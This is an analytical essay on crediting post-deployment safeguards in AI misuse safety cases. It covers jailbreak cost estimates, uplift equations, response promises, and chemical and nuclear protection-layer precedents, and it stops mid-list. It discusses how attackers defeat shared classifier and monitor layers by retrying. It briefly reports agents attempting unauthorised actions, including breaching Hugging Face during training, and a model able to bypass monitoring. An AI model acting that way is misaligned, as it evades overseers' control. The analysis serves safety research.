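*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, measures the cost of evasion in money instead of time. It reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, and estimates that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000. The testers broke both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300. A novice, as Clymer and colleagues define the term, could easily afford $300 and might be able to afford $14,000, so even the strongest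 safeguards tested may not put a jailbreak beyond a novice's budget. However, the $14,000 is a minimum, and the true cost could be well above what a novice can afford.

### The uplift equations

The next step converts attackers' time into risk. Clymer and colleagues define the uplift, U, as the expected harm each year with the protected assistant minus the expected harm if nobody had released it:

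U = R(post) − R(none)

Each R comes from the same kind of sum. For the protected assistant it is:

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. p_post(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker puts in time *t*, and f(t) is the distribution of time that attackers are willing to put in. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. Experts estimate most of these quantities, with help from tests of what the unprotected model can do.

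The safeguards enter through a rule that links the protected assistant to the unprotected one:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this rule, *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number of requests a novice makes per day with the unprotected model, and E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for those requests. Suppose an attack takes 40 requests at 2 a day, or 20 days with the unprotected model. If evading the safeguards adds 30 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success at day 50.

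The delay reduces risk because some attackers give up. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year and an attacker who completes the work has a 10% chance of success, while one who stops early has none. The other figures in this table are also invented:

| Situation | Days needed for a 10% chance | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 5% | 0.1 |
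| Unprotected assistant | 20 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Protected assistant | 50 | 15% | 0.3 |

The protected assistant therefore adds 0.2 successful attacks a year, compared with 1.1 for the unprotected one. The developer would multiply the number of added attacks by the damage from each success to get U.

Equation 2, as printed in May 2025, contains a mistake. It should give the risk with no assistant, but it uses the success curve for the *unprotected* assistant. With the figures above, R(none) would be 1.2 successes instead of 0.1, and the protected assistant would appear to prevent 0.9 attacks a year. The calculated uplift could never be positive, because safeguards can only slow an attacker down, and a model with no safeguards would score zero. Clymer and colleagues almost certainly meant to use the no-assistant curve, p_none, which they define but never use. Their description of the method in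 words is correct, but anyone who copied the equation into a real safety case would conclude that every model was safe.

The six assumptions that Clymer and colleagues list deserve more attention than the slip. They admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) drops this assumption. Its nine models of cyberattacks allow AI to change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. An assistant that makes an attack look easy might attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and a model that includes only time would leave them out.

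Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected model, however long the evasion takes. A sensible attacker who faced months of jailbreaking would use textbooks instead. If the evasion time is long enough, the rule gives an attacker with the assistant worse odds than one without it, so a cautious developer would not let p_post fall below p_none.

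### Three policies and a month to respond

So far the method describes the safeguards at a single point in time. Clymer and colleagues give their developer three policies to keep the conclusion true after release.

- **Test before release.** The developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below the limit.
- **Keep testing afterwards.** Testers may spend months looking for weaknesses. They also search the internet for jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets, as a novice might.
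- **Correct within a month.** If tests predict that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

Continued testing gives the developer the monitoring it needs, and the promise to correct covers both rapid response and withdrawal. Anthropic does something like this testing for its Claude Fable 5 model by inviting security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks through a reporting programme. However, Anthropic writes that there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. The developer Clymer and colleagues describe would have to turn each report into a new risk estimate, which is hard to do consistently without an agreed way to describe severity.

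To test whether a month is fast enough, they simulate a deployment many times. Attackers start at random moments, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears that makes the protected assistant behave like the unprotected one. Attackers who have already started keep their progress. In the earlier example, if evasion took the same time for every request, an attacker at day 25 of 50 would have done half the work. The attacker would need another 25 days without the jailbreak, but only 10 with it.

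Risk then rises gradually, because attackers still have to do the rest of the work, and settles at a higher level. In the published run, risk crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer has promised to act within one month, so it has time to spare. If no repair works, it can restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, a stand-in for however long a developer conservatively expects to need. The three months come from example settings for their model, and different settings would give a different answer. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead anyone new to attempt an attack, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak gets a lot of publicity. But the published pseudo-code appears to double-count progress made before the jailbreak. If the working simulation does the same, it overstates the danger.

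The comparison between the two periods still shows that a response plan can keep risk under a limit even after the safeguards fail completely, if harm builds up slowly enough. It also shows what a developer would need to estimate for a particular weapon before claiming this.

### The promise behind the argument

Clymer and colleagues arrange all this as a tree of claims with evidence underneath. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above the limit. Many of the claims are well supported, at least in theory. To show that the testers are at least as good as real novices, for example, the developer hires them for their technical skill, pays them large sums for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company.

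Claim C2.1 is that the developer will correct the deployment within one month of identifying the problem. The evidence is the three policies, one of which is to correct dangerous deployments within one month, so the claim rests on the developer's own promise. Claim C3, that safeguards will stay in place, rests on the same policies and on a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. The argument leaves out the developer's own reasons to weaken a safeguard or delay a repair, such as cost, complaints from customers or a rival's new model.

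The imbalance is surprising because the simulation depends so much on the promise. It assumes the safeguards have failed completely, so risk stays below the limit only if somebody acts in time. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising with "drills" before release, but only in a footnote, and the claim doesn't depend on anybody having passed one. The developer does test how well its regular updates stop known jailbreaks, but not whether managers would shut off a popular product if the updates weren't enough.

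The wording of C2.1 also changes within the paper. In the summary, the month begins when the developer identifies risk rising *towards* the limit, but in the full safety case it begins when the developer identifies risk *above* the limit. Under the second wording, the developer could keep its promise and still exceed the limit for a month, which would make the top claim false. The policy agrees with the summary, so the summary's version is probably the intended one.

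A related gap is that the simulated three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the promised month begins when the developer identifies the problem. With these example figures, the developer has about two months to notice the jailbreak. If attackers kept it private for ten weeks, a developer that then took its full month to respond would finish too late. A footnote suggests that the month should cover noticing as well as acting, and a real safety case would have to make that explicit.

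Clymer and colleagues anticipate several objections. They accept that a month is too slow if a jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave these fast threats as an open question. For slower threats, they say, a developer can adjust the period to the threat and would normally act as quickly as it could. They describe their equations as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. If every assumption were cautious, the method could keep raising false alarms, which would burden companies for no benefit. The AI Security Institute presents the template as one concrete approach among several and expects developers to adapt it.

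These are reasonable answers to the charge that the numbers are invented, but they do less to address the concern about the developer's promise. The option of restricting access shows that the developer *could* keep risk below the limit, since a company can clearly switch off its own service. But the uplift model doesn't include how the company makes decisions, so it can't show whether the developer would restrict access based on a forecast, before any harm had occurred and while paying customers depended on the service.

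The policy of testing before release also limits the credit the template gives to post-deployment controls. The developer in the opening decision wanted its monitoring team and withdrawal plan to bring 10 units of risk down to 4. Under the template, it could count bans and routine repairs towards the limit of 5, because it can test how many days they cost an attacker, and it could release the model if they brought the figure to 4. A promise to withdraw the model later would not lower the figure on release day, but is meant to keep it below 5 when somebody breaks the safeguards. The developer would therefore have to separate the effect of bans and repairs from that of possible withdrawal in its claimed 60% reduction, because only bans and repairs could help it pass the first test.

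## The case for refusing to count them

People who refuse credit altogether would leave out even the bans and routine repairs that the template from Clymer and colleagues counts on release day. No single source seems to make their argument in full, but several make parts of it, and together they run as follows:

1. The harms behind capability thresholds are immediate or impossible to undo.
2. A control that acts after release cannot reduce such harms.
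3. A response plan is a promise about future conduct, whereas a dangerous ability is something the model has now.
4. The company that must carry out the plan also bears the cost of doing so.

A release decision should therefore depend only on what the developer can show before release. The first two claims are the most important to this argument, because if they are true, it makes little difference how willing or well prepared the company is.

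### Irreversible harm can take a long time to prepare

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides the strongest textual support for the first claim. It sets capability thresholds only for risks whose harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion means that once the outcome has happened, people feel the severe harm immediately or no feasible remedy can prevent it. A critic can fairly object that OpenAI proposes to manage these harms partly with controls that work by repairing damage, even though it selected them because they can't be repaired.

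But the criterion describes only the outcome. A pathogen can't be recalled once released, but an attacker has to make it first. OpenAI's tests divide the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Only the last stage is irreversible. If the company bans an attacker who is still trying to acquire materials, and the ban ends the project, a control that acted after the model's release has prevented an irreversible harm. The second claim leaves this out because "after release" is easily mistaken for "after the harm".

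A harm meets OpenAI's criterion if it is either immediate or impossible to undo, so some harms that meet it still leave time to limit them. A new disease might take months to spread, though nobody could undo the deaths. People would feel a cyberattack on a power grid immediately, but engineers could restore the power.

How far this reply helps depends on the threat. These are rough judgements:

| Threat | What the developer could notice beforehand | Does the reply work? |
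|---|---|---|
| A novice making a known biological weapon | Many requests over weeks or months | Mostly, if the monitors recognise them |
| An expert who lacks one piece of information | Perhaps a single exchange | Barely, since a ban can't take back the answer |
| A cyberattack through a flaw the model has just found | Possibly a few hours of activity | Weakly, unless the victims can recover |
| A model acting without authorisation | Its actions and reasoning | Only while it can't evade the monitors |
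| Misuse of a model whose weights are public | Nothing on the developer's own systems | No |

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests drawing a firm line earlier for biological weapons and taking a more adaptive approach to cyberattacks, because physical defences against a biological attack are often harder, slower and more expensive to build than software patches. This complicates the table, since a biological project may give the developer more time to respond but leave society less able to cope if the response fails.

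There is some encouraging evidence that monitoring can catch models acting without authorisation. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass its monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

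A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, replies more broadly that biological, chemical and cyber misuse is "relatively low-stakes" for models that the company can take offline, because somebody will probably notice small-scale misuse before any large-scale misuse happens. This is plausible for cybercrime, where many people try small attacks, but less convincing for biological weapons, because a careful attacker has no reason to start with a small attack that would alert people. OpenAI acknowledges that developers may need significant safeguards against new kinds of severe harm before any such harm has occurred.

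### A promise about future conduct

The third claim is that a response plan is harder to verify than a capability. Another team can rerun a capability test today and check the result, but nobody can check today whether the company will still fund its response team in a year, or whether a manager will shut off a popular product on a Friday night.

Companies do change their plans. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards less than a year after it released Claude Opus 4. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced new voluntary measures, including a delay of at least six weeks to the training of the next model. He presented them as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Such measures are a weak basis for a safety case that has to hold for years.

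But the same objection applies to preventive safeguards. A filter protects people only while the company keeps running it, and the company can loosen it if customers complain. If promises earned no credit, filters would earn none either, and a developer could rely only on the inability argument, which the developer in the opening decision can no longer make.

Still, a withdrawal plan depends more on people's decisions than a filter does. The plan does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so a dangerous model stays online while managers hesitate. A filter keeps blocking requests during that time unless somebody decides to weaken it.

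A company can narrow this difference by making action the default. In August 2026, OpenAI described such a rule for its internal monitoring. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is still partly a promise, and OpenAI described it for its own research, not for paying customers. But it depends less on a manager's courage than a plan to "consider withdrawal" would. The third claim therefore seems to support giving a plan less credit the more it depends on human decisions, but not denying credit to every plan.

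### Who pays for the response

Acting on a plan can slow a developer's research and weaken its competitive position. OpenAI wrote that its tighter security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It later said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported.

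These examples support both sides. OpenAI acted despite the disruption, but it was mostly interrupting its own research. Withdrawing a product would also disrupt paying customers, and managers would have to weigh a certain loss against a harm that might never happen. A separate argument is that companies may take less care before release because they expect to fix problems later.

The conflict of interest also exists before release, since a company that delays a model loses revenue too. The fourth claim is therefore a better argument about who should decide than about which controls should count. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, noting that food and drug makers aren't the sole judges of their own products' safety. They want independent bodies to help set AI risk thresholds and monitor risk levels. According to Diario TI, Amodei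 has proposed letting regulators block releases that pose an unacceptable risk. If a regulator could also order a withdrawal, the decision would no longer belong to the company that loses revenue from it, and the fourth claim would be much weaker.

### Three versions of refusal

People who say that safeguards shouldn't count can mean quite different things. The invented figures from the opening decision (100 units of risk unprotected, 10 with refusals and filters, 4 if the later controls count, and a limit of 5) show how much depends on which they mean:

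| Version | What it forbids | Result in the opening decision |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds judged with safeguards off | Using safeguards to argue that the model never crossed the threshold | The model crosses the threshold, but the developer may release it if the later controls count |
| Release judged without post-deployment controls | Counting those controls towards adequate protection | Risk stays at 10, so the developer needs better refusals or filters |
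| An absolute ceiling | Releasing any model with the dangerous ability | No release, even if a better filter cut the risk to 1 |

Under the mild version of this view, companies judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold with its safeguards off. This version has the most support, and OpenAI already follows it. It also fits the role that Koessler and colleagues give to capability thresholds, which is to trigger additional safety measures before a company may go ahead. It would be circular to let those measures determine whether the threshold applies. But Koessler and colleagues support only this mild version. They want companies to pair each threshold with measures that should keep the estimated risk acceptable, so safeguards count once the model has crossed it.

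The Berkeley researchers take a similar position for a different reason. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends that "some" thresholds leave out guardrails, because attackers can easily get round virtually all of them with jailbreaks or remove them by further training. The paper, whose five authors also wrote *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, limits this judgement to the technology of early 2025. The best safeguards have since become harder to break, which weakens the reason for models that customers can reach only through the company's servers. It remains a good reason where attackers can retrain the model themselves.

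**Release judged without post-deployment controls.** Nobody seems to have defended this version in full. The Berkeley researchers want policies that prevent intolerable harms from ever occurring, instead of safeguards that merely respond to them, but this doesn't exclude post-deployment controls. They divide measures by whether they come before or after the harm, not the release, so banning an attacker in time would count as prevention. They also observe that a company can quickly make a closed model unavailable but can't do the same once it has published the weights, so they evidently see some value in withdrawal.

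xAI's answer-rate criterion for weapons had this effect in practice, though xAI didn't present it as a principle. Amodei has suggested that a model reaching a threshold should need evidence of specific safety properties before deployment, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reported. Read strictly, this would exclude a response plan, which isn't a property of a model. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. That sounds like a reason to examine the plan, not to ignore it.

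Newman and colleagues come close in spirit to proposing an absolute ceiling on AI abilities. They write that "we must learn how to say no to future AI releases", and they describe intolerable-risk thresholds as one of the only barriers to the release of truly dangerous models. In their longer paper, they call intolerable risks "absolute" and accept no benefit as a reason to tolerate them. But these thresholds limit risk, which safeguards may reduce while the ability remains. They also draw no explicit red lines in the paper, and they say that crossing some thresholds should lead to more risk management rather than an immediate halt.

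Reaching OpenAI's Critical level does not rule out release either, since the company released GPT-6 Astra after the model had reached it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

OpenAI moved closer to supporting a ceiling on capability in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the reason: even if AI were perfectly aligned, something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". This is an argument for a ceiling because better alignment would not remove the problem. But OpenAI would let the limits rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and human capabilities grow, and the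 limits apply to general intelligence rather than a specific ability such as helping to make weapons.

### What refusal would cost

The obvious drawback is that useful models stay unreleased. Under the second version, the developer in the opening decision would have to halve its remaining risk with better prevention, which might take months or prove impossible. In the meantime, nobody could use the model for medical research or to find flaws in their own software.

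A developer could also reach the limit by making its filter stricter, but this would disrupt ordinary users' work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If only blocking counted, developers would have a reason to block even more. A monitoring team can let an ambiguous request through and investigate the account afterwards, but the developer would get no credit for that.

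Refusing to count post-deployment controls also gives developers a reason to understate what their models can do. They could do so without lying, by spending less time drawing out a model's abilities, testing it with weaker tools, or treating a borderline result as a pass. The temptation is greatest under an absolute ceiling, where crossing the threshold means losing the product. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* makes the related point that thresholds shouldn't discourage developers from honestly trying to detect small increases in dangerous ability.

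OpenAI's conduct with Astra is a partial counterexample. OpenAI disclosed that the model might be Critical before its evaluations had established that it was. But the company's framework allowed it to release a Critical model once the safeguards were good enough. It might have been less forthcoming if the announcement had meant it could never release Astra.

### Requiring a control without crediting it

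A rule can make a control, such as monitoring, a condition of release without lowering the estimated risk because of it. Car inspectors can likewise insist on working seat belts without accepting them as compensation for bad brakes. Refusing to count controls therefore doesn't have to lead developers to stop monitoring, as some opponents fear.

Companies already impose such requirements on themselves. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, but it did not publish a figure for how much this reduces the risk. Anthropic's 2025 standard treated rapid response in much the same way.

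The invented figures show what a developer gains in safety by running the controls without counting them. Assume that the monitoring team and withdrawal plan really would remove 60% of the remaining risk:

| Rule | Risk after prevention | Risk if the later controls work | Risk if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls required and fully credited | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Controls required but not credited | 5 | 2 | 5 |

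With full credit, the developer meets the limit of 5 only if the later controls work, and if they fail, the risk is twice the limit. Without credit, the developer has to reach 5 through prevention alone, so the risk stays within the limit even if the monitoring team misses everything, and the later controls provide a safety margin. This is probably the best argument for refusing credit, and it doesn't depend on the claim that response always comes too late. The drawback is the delay while the developer improves its prevention from 10 to 5.

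A requirement can also become a formality if nobody counts what the monitoring team achieves, because a company could satisfy the rule with a small team that rarely catches anything. Regulators could prevent this by also setting performance standards, such as a maximum response time that the company must demonstrate in drills. The company would then have a reason to build a good team even though the team's work would not lower the risk figure used for release.

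## The case for limited credit, and how nuclear and chemical safety ration it

A monitoring team that has shown in drills what it can do deserves more credit than one that has only been described in a plan. Under limited credit, a safety case would count what the drills support, on five conditions: the developer has tested the control, the control is independent of the safeguards it backs up, it is fast enough for a named threat, the credit is capped, and the credit lapses when circumstances change.

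No major AI framework sets all five conditions. Chemical engineers have used conditions close to these for about 30 years, and nuclear regulators have rules about how far the last line of protection can make up for the earlier ones.

### How chemical plants count their protections

Layer-of-protection analysis, or LOPA, estimates how often a particular accident will happen at a chemical plant. Several companies developed the method in the 1990s, and the standard textbook came out in 2001. An analyst picks one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that by the chance that each protection fails when the plant needs it:

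accident frequency = frequency of the cause × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails × …

Analysts usually round the values to powers of ten. A manual from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives the example of an overfilled tank of acrylonitrile, a toxic liquid whose vapour could kill up to three people. The company in the example tolerates such an accident once in 100,000 years.

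| Part of the analysis | Value | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| The tank's level control fails | Once in 10 years | Starts the accident |
| An automatic interlock stops the feed pump | Fails 1 time in 100 | Before the spill |
| A gas detector closes an emergency valve | Fails 1 time in 10 | After the spill starts |
| An alarm in a nearby building, with a ventilation shut-off | Fails 1 time in 10 | After vapour escapes |
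| Deaths from the vapour | Once in 100,000 years | |

Two of the three layers act after the chemical has escaped, but each still earns a tenfold credit because the consequence in this analysis is people breathing the vapour, and these layers act before anyone has. The same distinction between release and harm weakened the case for refusing credit.

AIChE sets strict conditions, though. A layer must be independent of the cause and of the other layers, and able to prevent the consequence completely. It must also work reliably for a stated period. Auditors must be able to check it, access controls must protect it from tampering, and someone must review and approve any change to it.

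*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) adds that a layer gets no credit if the plant doesn't maintain it well enough to perform as claimed. Bridges and Dowell, the 2001 textbook's principal authors, complain that many analysts now pick values from a list without checking them against their own plant.

The best example is the pressure relief valve. Company studies found that the valve failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But 1% to 4% of the time, somebody had cut off the relief valve by leaving a neighbouring valve closed, even though that neighbouring valve was tagged to be open. A later guidebook therefore set the failure rate for the whole arrangement at 10%, until a site could prove it did better or installed something more reliable.

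By the same rule, a plan to withdraw a model includes the manager who has to approve the withdrawal, so the developer has to count the manager's failures as well as failures of the switch that takes the model offline.

### Crediting a person who answers an alarm

Monitoring and rapid response depend on people, so the closest precedent in chemical safety is an operator who responds to an alarm. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers this case in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which treats an alarm and the response to it as cutting risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that wants to claim a larger reduction must meet the stricter engineering standard for safety instrumented systems, with the operator counted as part of the system.

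*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group wrote after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, sets the same limit for alarms that run through a plant's ordinary control system. It also says that an alarm is only part of a layer, because someone still has to work out what to do and do it in time. These requirements are close to the four steps that a post-deployment control needs.

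Even the tenfold credit isn't automatic. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, accept a 10% failure rate on expert judgement alone only if none of these is true:

- The operator has less than 15 minutes to notice, diagnose and fix the problem.
- The operator has no explicit criteria or instructions for responding.
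- A critical or emergency response involves several people.
- The operator gets no feedback on whether the action worked.

If any of them applies, the plant must support the figure with a calculation or its own data. An AI developer's withdrawal plan would probably fail on at least two counts, because the decision involves several people and a plan to "consider withdrawal" has no explicit criteria. Bans give poor feedback, since the company may not know whether the attacker has come back under another name. The developer could still receive credit, but would need drills to support it.

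Bridges and colleagues also usually want the longest permitted response to take no more than half the time between the warning and the accident. The plant must have drill data showing that its workers can finish within that limit. *Key Issues* reports that most companies they deal with have no such tests for human responses, so the chemical industry often breaks its own rule.

The independence rules are just as demanding. An operator whose mistake started the accident can't also count as the protection against it, because whatever caused the mistake, such as tiredness or poor instructions, may still be there. An analysis also can't count the same work group twice, so an AI developer's response team would count once, however many duties it had. The first rule also suggests that the manager who loosened a filter shouldn't decide whether the resulting jailbreak is serious.

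Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, writes that HSE would also reject a claim if the operator relied on the control system's own sensor, used equipment that belongs to another layer, or had other demands on their time. The last of these matters for a monitoring team. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* discusses how nuisance alarms and alarm floods affect operators, and a team that reviews thousands of false alerts a day could easily have the same problems.

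The tenfold ceiling on credit would not have constrained the developer in the opening decision. A tenfold credit would cut its 10 units of risk to 1, and the developer claimed only a 60% cut, to 4. It would have more difficulty proving that the response team was independent and quick enough.

### Evacuation and other emergency response

Emergency response is the outermost barrier in AIChE's list of protections, but being listed doesn't mean it gets credit. The UK fuel-storage guidance comes closest to a rule, allowing that detecting an overflow, sounding an alarm and evacuating may together count as a protection layer when the analysis concerns the risk to one individual. They don't count when it concerns a whole population, because some people will get out and others won't, so the layer can't prevent the consequence. Analysts instead include evacuation in their estimate of how many people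 the accident would harm.

Under the guidance, firefighting systems also don't count as protection for people against this kind of explosion, because they can't realistically stop the vapour from igniting or shield people from the blast. Occasional, unplanned checks by staff don't count either.

The chemical rule allows credit for some measures that act after a release, but it denies separate credit to a response that only reduces the number of victims. Under this test, a ban that ends a weapons project would count, but a hospital plan for the victims of an attack would not, however many lives it saved. If a developer withdrew its model after a first attack, the withdrawal could count as a safeguard against a second attack but not against the first.

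### When two layers fail together

LOPA multiplies the layers' failure rates, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. If two independent layers each fail 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both layers, such as a power cut. These shared failures happen 2% of the time. Each layer also fails for its own reasons 8% of the time, and those separate failures coincide about 0.6% of the time. Both layers therefore fail together about 2.6% of the time (0.02 + 0.08²), so a fairly modest connection more than doubles the 1% rate for independent layers.

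The connection is much stronger when a monitoring team sees only the classifier's logs, which leave out every request the classifier misses. Here is what happens to 1,000 dangerous requests if the classifier misses 10% of them, and the team, given independent information, would also miss 10%:

| Connection between the two layers | Requests that both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A fifth of each layer's failures share a cause | About 26 |
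| The team sees only the classifier's logs | 100 |

In the last row, a developer that multiplied the two rates anyway would report a tenth of the true number.

The table slightly understates the value of monitoring, because the monitoring team can ban a person as well as catch a request. An attacker who tries 20 requests before finding a wording that works leaves 20 entries in the log, and the company can use those to justify closing the account. This defence fails against someone who arrives with a finished universal jailbreak or who practised on another account, so classifier logs deserve some credit against clumsy attackers but almost none against prepared ones.

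The chemical sources disagree about how much dependence between protection layers to tolerate. Bridges and colleagues say in *Key Issues* that layer of protection analysis (LOPA) can't be used unless the layers are independent, and that otherwise the analyst must use a fuller method that traces combinations of failures. AIChE concedes that absolute independence is unattainable, since a plant's layers share power and maintenance staff, for example, and asks that the remaining dependence be too small to matter statistically. The UK guidance allows "sufficient" independence if the company analyses the possible failures in detail. AI developers would struggle to meet even the least strict of these standards, because their safeguards often share a model, its training data or input text.

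### Five levels in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers call their arrangement defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes the international safety standards, describes five levels:

| Level | Purpose | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Cautious design, good construction |
| 2 | Detect abnormal operation and correct it | Control and monitoring systems |
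| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency cooling |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident and keep radioactive material in | Containment, plans for a damaged core |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a radioactive release | Off-site sheltering and evacuation |

An AI developer's monitoring team that bans an attacker before he has a weapon is closer to level 2 or 3 than to level 5, although both the team and level 5 act "after release". A nuclear release is the escape of radioactive material, whereas a model's release only makes the harm possible. The counterpart of level 5 is the work of hospitals, vaccine makers and public health agencies after an attack, which the developer mostly doesn't control.

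Under the IAEA's design standard, a strong last level cannot excuse the absence of an earlier one. Plants must keep every level available and make the levels as independent of one another as practicable, and having several levels is no reason to keep operating without one of them. A developer couldn't use this principle to defend replacing its filter with a response team. The opening decision is less clear-cut because the filter is in place and falls only slightly short, and the principle is less firm on small trades between working levels than on a missing level.

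US emergency planning shows more clearly which trade-offs regulators accept. The planning zones around a large reactor extend about 10 miles for direct exposure to a radioactive plume and about 50 miles for contaminated food and water. In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted an alternative rule for small modular reactors and other new designs. Its plume zone covers the area where people could receive more than 1 rem of radiation in the 96 hours after a release, taking into account how likely the accidents are. If the risk is small enough, the zone can end at the plant's fence.

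The trade here is the reverse of the one in the opening decision. An operator with a safer reactor can do less emergency planning, but can't run a more dangerous reactor by improving its evacuation plan. Under an equivalent AI rule, a developer with an excellent filter could keep a smaller response team, while a developer with a mediocre filter would get no relief.

Regulators require emergency planning, the last level of protection, because it helps, but they don't let it compensate for weaknesses in the reactor. A modelling study for the NRC compared formal emergency programmes with improvised responses at two representative plant sites, and the population's radiation dose was lower with the formal programme in every analysis.

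The nuclear rule has its own weakness. If the operator underestimates the risk, the plan will be too small for the accident that happens. An AI developer's risk estimates are much less certain than a reactor designer's, which is a reason to be careful about this trade too.

### How far the comparison holds

Most plant failures are accidents. A level sensor fails because of corrosion or poor maintenance, and engineers can estimate how often that happens. AI misuse involves people who look for a failure and try again when they don't find one.

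A low failure rate per request offers less protection when attackers can retry. Suppose two layers together let through 1% of dangerous requests, and an attacker tries 100 unrelated wordings. The chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. With the shared cause from the earlier example, where 2.6% get through, it's about 93%. Bans would lower both figures by cutting some attackers off early, so the speed of bans matters more here than in the simple multiplication. Attackers will also look for weaknesses that the layers share, because a single trick then defeats both. A developer that measured a one-fifth overlap in ordinary traffic should expect a higher one under attack.

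LOPA's users have doubts about it that also apply to AI safety cases. Chambers calls the method "not well suited to complex systems", because connected failures violate its assumptions. Massello (2026) reports that LOPA's originators have always been reluctant to count favourable circumstances, such as the chance that nobody is near a leak. Plants can't periodically validate such factors, and changes in them usually go unnoticed. The safety case template from Clymer and colleagues depends on a similar factor, the share of attackers who give up when the work takes longer. An estimate of that share may well be right, but the developer can't test it with a drill.

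The difference in data between AI developers and industrial plants is smaller than it first appears. Bridges and colleagues note that 20 years of operation may not give a site enough failures to calculate a reliable rate. They also think a plant should report 20 to 100 near misses for every real loss, and estimate that the industry reports about two. An AI developer can stage hundreds of attacks in a month, but hired testers may not behave like real attackers, and the next attack may be unlike any in the test set.

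Feakins, Habli and Morgan want AI safety cases to draw more on older industries, but they see limits to what carries over. They note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and they expect many quantitative methods to struggle with systems as unpredictable as frontier AI. That expectation is a reason not to treat a tenfold credit as a measured property of a monitoring team. But they also argue that if nothing carried over, the success of safety cases elsewhere would be no reason to use them for AI.

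Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases, which tend to argue, once the model is finished, that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and testing is only one step among many. Feakins and colleagues want developers to try to remove a hazard first, for instance by changing what the model learns in training, and only then reduce the risk that remains. Their sample safety argument has separate branches for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. It supports including post-deployment controls but doesn't specify how much weight they should have.

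They also recommend the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until any further improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth. This would change the opening decision even under full credit, because a developer that had reached 4 units, against a limit of 5, would still have to improve its filter if it could do so at reasonable cost.

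### A draft rule for limited credit

These precedents suggest a rule that a safety case could apply to one threat at a time:

1. **Tested.** Count only the reduction that the team achieves in unannounced drills, which must include the person with authority to withdraw the model.
2. **Independent.** Count a detection only if it comes from a source that still works when the blocking safeguards miss the request. The whole response team counts once.
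3. **Fast.** The response time in drills must be no more than half the shortest plausible time to harm.
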